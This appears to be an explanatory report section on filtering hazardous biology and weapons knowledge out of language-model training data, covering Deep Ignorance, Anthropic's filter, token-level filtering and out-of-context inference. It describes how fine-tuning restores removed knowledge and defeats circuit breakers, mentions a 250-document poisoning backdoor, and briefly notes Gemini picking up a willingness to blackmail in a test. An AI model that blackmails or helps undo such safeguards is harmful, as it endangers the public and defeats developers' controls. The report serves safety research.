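A developer who wants a model to know nothing useful about biological weapons has no list of documents to remove, and a vast number of papers, textbooks and web pages touch on the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used software to identify such documents by topic, removed them and trained models on the rest.

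They were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A company can't control or recall those copies, so a model that never learned the material would be safer to release.

### Keywords, then a classifier

The researchers used 24,453 scientific papers as examples of what to remove. The papers were collected for WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public test of knowledge related to such weapons. Its biology questions cover facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones.

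A language model processed 15,231 of these papers, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and checked that each term was relevant. This produced a list of 6,178 terms. Any training document that contained two or more of them counted as suspect.

The strong filter deleted every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of the 410 million web pages in the main stage of training (about 35 million pages) and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it kept the suspect documents that a classifier (a small model trained on 198,184 labeled documents) classified as harmless, so it deleted only 4.96% of the documents.

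Filtering was cheap. Even a version that used the classifier in both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### Scores with and without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total. This avoided the shorter training that complicated Kandpal's removal experiment.

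The WMDP questions were flawed in that a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of the questions without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those and kept the other 868. They also ran a harder version that hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
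|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazard-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the weakly filtered model kept half of the original model's advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may come from eliminating implausible answers, but some could come from knowledge in documents that the filter missed.

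Filtering barely changed general knowledge, though the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Neither filter was clearly better at removing the hazardous material. With only one model for each filter, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

Even the unfiltered model could answer only about half of the original WMDP biology questions, because the researchers stopped adding training at that point. The results therefore don't show how much knowledge a leading commercial model would lose if its training data were filtered.

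### Why this works when deleting one page doesn't

Restoring any one of the 35 million deleted pages probably would not have changed the scores. The filter removed nearly all the support for the topic at once, so it didn't have to identify the pages that mattered most.

The keyword list caught 98% of the documents on the hazardous topics in a labeled test set. On BLOOM's rough curve for trivia facts, deleting 98% of the relevant documents lowers accuracy by 17 points, while deleting one in 10,000 changes almost nothing. The curve doesn't apply directly to biology exams, but deleting nearly all the relevant documents should still lower accuracy there far more than deleting a tiny fraction of them.

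Deleting too much may also have helped. Nadkarni's models completely stopped learning facts only when the researchers also replaced documents that mentioned just one part of a fact. A keyword list works more like that broader replacement, because it also removes papers that teach the vocabulary and background without stating any of the test answers.

The evidence for this is mixed, though. The version with the classifier in both stages kept more documents and scored 35.3% and 25.7% on the two biology tests, about the same as with the strong filter. But O'Brien and colleagues set that classifier to be very cautious, so it still removed a lot of harmless biology.

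### Putting the material back

Someone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the WMDP papers, including those the test questions were based on. They trained the model on all the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

The filtered models resisted this training far better than the unfiltered model with safeguards added afterwards. Earlier safeguards of that type typically failed within a few hundred training steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

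This fits the unlearning experiments, where removing knowledge differed from suppressing it, and the results for rare text in Hubble and OLMo 2. Two passes over a paper don't teach a model much, and an attacker who adds 24,453 papers restores far less text than the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a long attack. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can do that can probably run it for longer. They think collecting good training material would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

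Filtering can fail quickly when the removed material is easy to get. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of words. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, and the gap grew as the models got larger, from eight million to three billion parameters. But further training on the removed virus families restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 in computing time for the largest models. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can release a model's weights, as the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out.

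Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the summaries, so the two safeguards work best together. None of the models withstood further training combined with a summary in the prompt.

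If a user can find the right paper, the model may not add much, because the user could just read it. This weakness could even be useful to a company that runs its own chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving vetted scientists a version that can search a restricted database, while everyone else gets the same model without it.

### Oil prices and a basketball tournament

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how often their filters made mistakes on the real training data, because labeling enough of it would have been too much work, but they looked at a few deleted documents from each source. Even the weak filter removed a news story about oil prices, apparently because it mentioned a new strain of COVID-19, and a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. It also removed a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Most of the deletions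 from that group of forums were probably mistakes.

On the labeled test set, only 44% of the documents flagged by the keyword list were about the hazardous topics. That set was unusually difficult because it consisted largely of biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged. Still, the researchers conclude that their filters probably delete a lot of harmless text. Standard tests may not reveal the resulting gaps in a model's knowledge, because few people test for subjects such as college basketball in 2020.

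Missed documents are a bigger problem for safety. If a collection had a million documents on the topic, a filter that caught 98% would leave 20,000, and some facts could still have hundreds of mentions. The filter may also miss more than 2% in practice, because the researchers built it mostly from English scientific papers and it could overlook a translation or an informal explanation that avoids technical terms.

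*Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) describes a method meant to reduce the harm from documents that a filter misses. The labeled documents stay in the training data but can change only a designated part of the model, which the developer can later switch off. Once that part specializes in the topic, unlabeled documents on the same topic mostly change it too. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better tradeoff between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than deleting only the biology articles. It also did better than deleting the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science as well.

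Neither approach deals with ordinary science that implies the filtered information. A classifier judges documents one at a time, so it will pass five harmless pages that together reveal something none of them states.

### Anthropic's filter, and what other developers report

In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, gave every training document a harmfulness score, deleted those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They replaced the deleted documents with others from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered collections had the same number of documents.

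Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it measures the fall against the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Two thirds of the advantage remained. By the same calculation, O'Brien's filters removed 42% to 46% of the advantage on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Anthropic's model had a smaller advantage to begin with, and its test wasn't limited to biology, so the smaller reduction doesn't show that its filter was worse. Scores on general knowledge, prose, computer code and harmless science didn't fall significantly.

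Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what counts as harmful did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about the hazardous topics than one trained without any filter, probably because real web pages differ from the artificial documents. A classifier that scores well on its own test may therefore still be a poor filter.

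OpenAI said it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). A later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), reports a finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. It adds that developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to work out why some filters do better than others. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

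Filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors, a distinction drawn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind's Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits that Gemini picked up from example answers written by another model. These included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in an artificial test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples didn't remove the habits, but replacing the answers with ones from a different model did. Other examples by the original model probably carried the same habits in a form nobody recognized.

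### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole pages must either discard the useful text around a hazardous paragraph or leave the paragraph in. Such fragments can greatly affect what a model learns. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from short French quotations in English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and tried to preserve nearby subjects such as biology. A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, because a word like "virus" could also refer to computer security. They then either masked or removed the medical tokens. With masking, the model could still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. With removal, they also replaced each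 one with a blank marker.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to learn to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model with token removal, an unfiltered model could do this with about one 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents filtered out, it would need about one 30th.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. One answer to a health question described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models did slightly worse in biology, but their scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change.

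Token removal was also harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford compared token removal with RMU, one of the unlearning methods that damaged neighboring biographies in Hubble. When they trained the largest models on medical papers, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered model.

These factors grew with model size, which is encouraging, but they are relative. A larger filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but it still predicts medical text better than a smaller filtered one. Safety depends on whether a model knows enough to be dangerous, which the factor of 7,000 doesn't measure.

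When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more data, and a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, but it will perform worse overall.

### Finding Paris from a list of distances

Even a perfect classifier would leave the indirect evidence in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine such evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction from an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", to well-known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements included that fact.

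A person could solve this with a globe. All the points 16,900 kilometers from Sydney form a circle, and the points at the given distance from Tokyo form another, which crosses the first in at most two places. A third distance shows which one is right. To make this harder, the researchers left out all cities within 2,000 kilometers of the unnamed place and added small errors to the distances.

The researchers trained ten models, each on about 5,000 statements per city for five cities identified only by code numbers. When asked directly which city a code number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also often pick out a typical local food. They did both without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer. The trained models therefore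 seem to have worked out the cities during training.

Deleting any one of the 5,000 statements about Paris would have made no difference, and a filter for pages that reveal the city would have removed none of them.

In another task, the models trained on individual coin flips. Someone would need at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases, based on the probability it gave to the answer 80%.

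The task in this experiment was much simpler than rebuilding a field of science. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. A model trained on filtered data may have no such knowledge. The statements were also unusually tidy, with thousands of measurements of the same thing and nothing irrelevant in between.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time probably could not do this with dangerous knowledge. But they were writing in 2024 about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best models are now far more capable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested.

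Later results support this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could use descriptions of invented chatbots from its earlier training to work out which of them had produced a set of sample answers, but the smaller GPT-4o mini couldn't. Models can also draw much broader conclusions than their examples state. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then generally behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. No filter would flag a list of old bird names. However, these experiments all used fine-tuning, and none tested whether a model could recover a subject that a developer had filtered out.

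### Can a capable model rebuild what was removed?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Much of it also consists of experimental results, such as which of many plausible procedures works in a laboratory. A model can't reliably deduce these results from a textbook, just as it can't deduce the woman's phone number from the rules for phone numbers.

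A model that had to work out the missing steps would probably need to reason at length. Rathi and Radford point out that this would give a company's monitoring software more chances to detect misuse. This helps only when the company runs the model itself.

However, larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford therefore warn that filtering could become less effective again at some size, once a model can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses. The text models in their experiments and in *Deep Ignorance* had at most 6.9 billion parameters, far too few to settle this. The finding that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of every size tested is a reason for concern, although a backdoor is much simpler than a scientific skill.

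Current models can also search the web and reason through a problem in many steps, abilities that these experiments mostly excluded. Even if a model didn't infer the missing knowledge during training, it can still help someone who wants that knowledge if it knows enough general science to understand a paper or work out the next step when asked.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a leading model trained without a hazardous topic could reconstruct it using all its abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data.

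How long filtering stays effective probably depends on the subject. It should last longest for details that someone had to discover by experiment and that few documents report. It helps less with nerve agents, because some of the hazardous knowledge follows from ordinary chemistry. A filter could still remove production methods and practical advice, which are harder to derive.
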